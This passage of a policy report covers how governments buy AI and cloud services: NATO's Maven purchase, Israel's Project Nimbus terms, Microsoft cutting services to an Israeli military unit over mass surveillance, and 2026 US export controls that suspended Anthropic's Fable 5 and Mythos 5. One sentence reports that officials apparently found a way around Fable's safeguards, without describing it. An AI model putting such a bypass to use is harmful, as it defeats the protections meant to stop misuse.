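NATO also bought AI directly in March 2025, when its agency acquired a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for the alliance's operational headquarters. The Pentagon relies on the same platform, and its trouble replacing Claude inside Maven is a fair guide to what a change of model could involve for NATO.

### Israel's contract and Microsoft's withdrawal

In 2021 Israel awarded Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion, to Google and Amazon, which were to serve the government from data centres inside the country. A finance ministry lawyer said at the time that the terms barred the companies from shutting down services or denying them to particular government bodies.

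In October 2025, the Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported further terms that barred Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access, even if its use broke their ordinary terms of service. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations. Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at classified or military work connected with weapons or intelligence, so the contract may be weak evidence of how Israel buys services for its most secret systems.

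Microsoft was not a Nimbus supplier, but in August 2025 the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft opened an inquiry, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, citing its rule against mass surveillance of civilians. It said the inquiry had relied on Microsoft's own business records and had not involved reading the customer's files. Microsoft's cyber security work for Israel continued.

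Microsoft's action is the clearest public case of a supplier withdrawing services from a military customer because of how that customer used them. Jarnecki, whose research Amazon supported, found no example of a company unilaterally suspending a national-security cloud, and every provider he interviewed disputed that it would do so. But he finished gathering data in April 2025, five months before Microsoft acted.

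The withdrawal had limited effect because the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the August story, well before the services stopped, the Guardian reported. Microsoft could enforce its rule because the unit was renting space on machines that Microsoft ran. Anthropic's Pentagon contract had a similar rule about Americans, but Anthropic had no such control over the classified copies of Claude. With air-gapped systems like Britain's, Google is closer to Anthropic's position, although Google employees manage the British one.

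Israel's terms with Google and Amazon address a supplier's own decision to leave, but they could not excuse an American company from obeying a US government order.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable is the public version of Mythos, with added safeguards. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the technique exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

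The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everybody. Its other models kept working.

The order's licence rule applied equally to officials from allies such as Britain and rivals such as Russia. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one of the order's two legal grounds was the risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release, but the order, as Anthropic described it, contained no exception for the institute.

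On 26 June the department exempted some "trusted partners" from its controls on Mythos, and Anthropic said those it could serve were American organisations. The controls ended on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

No allied government appears to have said publicly that the interruption harmed its defence work. The interruption lasted less than three weeks and affected newly released models, so few governments could have come to depend on them. The precedent matters more, because the department had never before treated access to a model as an export. When the controls ended, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on releases of future models. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, after talks with officials. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) warned that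 businesses and governments abroad could lose access to the most advanced American systems.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented laboratory, had installed its model on an isolated British defence cloud before receiving a similar order. The installed copy would keep working, while a customer using the model over the internet would lose access the same evening. Larkfield could not send the ministry a new version without a licence, and might not be able to explain a fault to its engineers. Since the June order also covered transfers within a country, the ministry might need American permission to pass its copy to another British department.

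Jarnecki thinks buyers exaggerate some dangers, including the American law that can compel companies to hand over data held abroad, and should worry more about dependence and geopolitics. He advises governments to accept some dependence and reduce it where they can, since even a government that runs its own machines relies on foreign chips. Others, such as Chi Onwurah, who chairs a House of Commons committee, want to go further. She said relying on a few big American companies for civilian public services "leaves us seriously exposed" and called for more domestic suppliers, according to Sky News' *Palantir's role in UK public services branded 'unacceptable' by committee report* (2026).

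Britain chose Google for defence partly to run the same technology as the Americans. A British model on British machines would be harder for Washington to interrupt, but it would be less compatible with American systems and probably somewhat worse. Keeping a copy of a good open-weight model in reserve would cost less, and would keep basic services running while officials looked for a replacement.

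All four buyers keep most of their contracts secret, so what follows on usage restrictions rests on announcements and press reports.

| Buyer | Grades | Who approves | Where data and staff must be | Usage restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | OFFICIAL, SECRET, TOP SECRET | Accreditors at SECRET and above; in defence, the programme's owner carries the risk | Dedicated equipment from SECRET up; both big deals keep data in Britain, and Google's team is based there | Google works to the ministry's ethics policy |
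| Australia | OFFICIAL: Sensitive, PROTECTED, SECRET, TOP SECRET | The customer's authorising officer; the signals directorate at TOP SECRET | Amazon's Top Secret cloud is to be in Australia, with cleared staff | Not public |
| NATO | NATO RESTRICTED to COSMIC TOP SECRET | NATO or national accreditation authorities | Google keeps the data on members' territory | Not public |
| Israel | Confidential, Secret, Top Secret | Not public for these services | Nimbus data centres are in Israel; the intelligence unit also used Microsoft storage in the Netherlands | Nimbus reportedly forbids cut-offs; Microsoft enforced its own rule |
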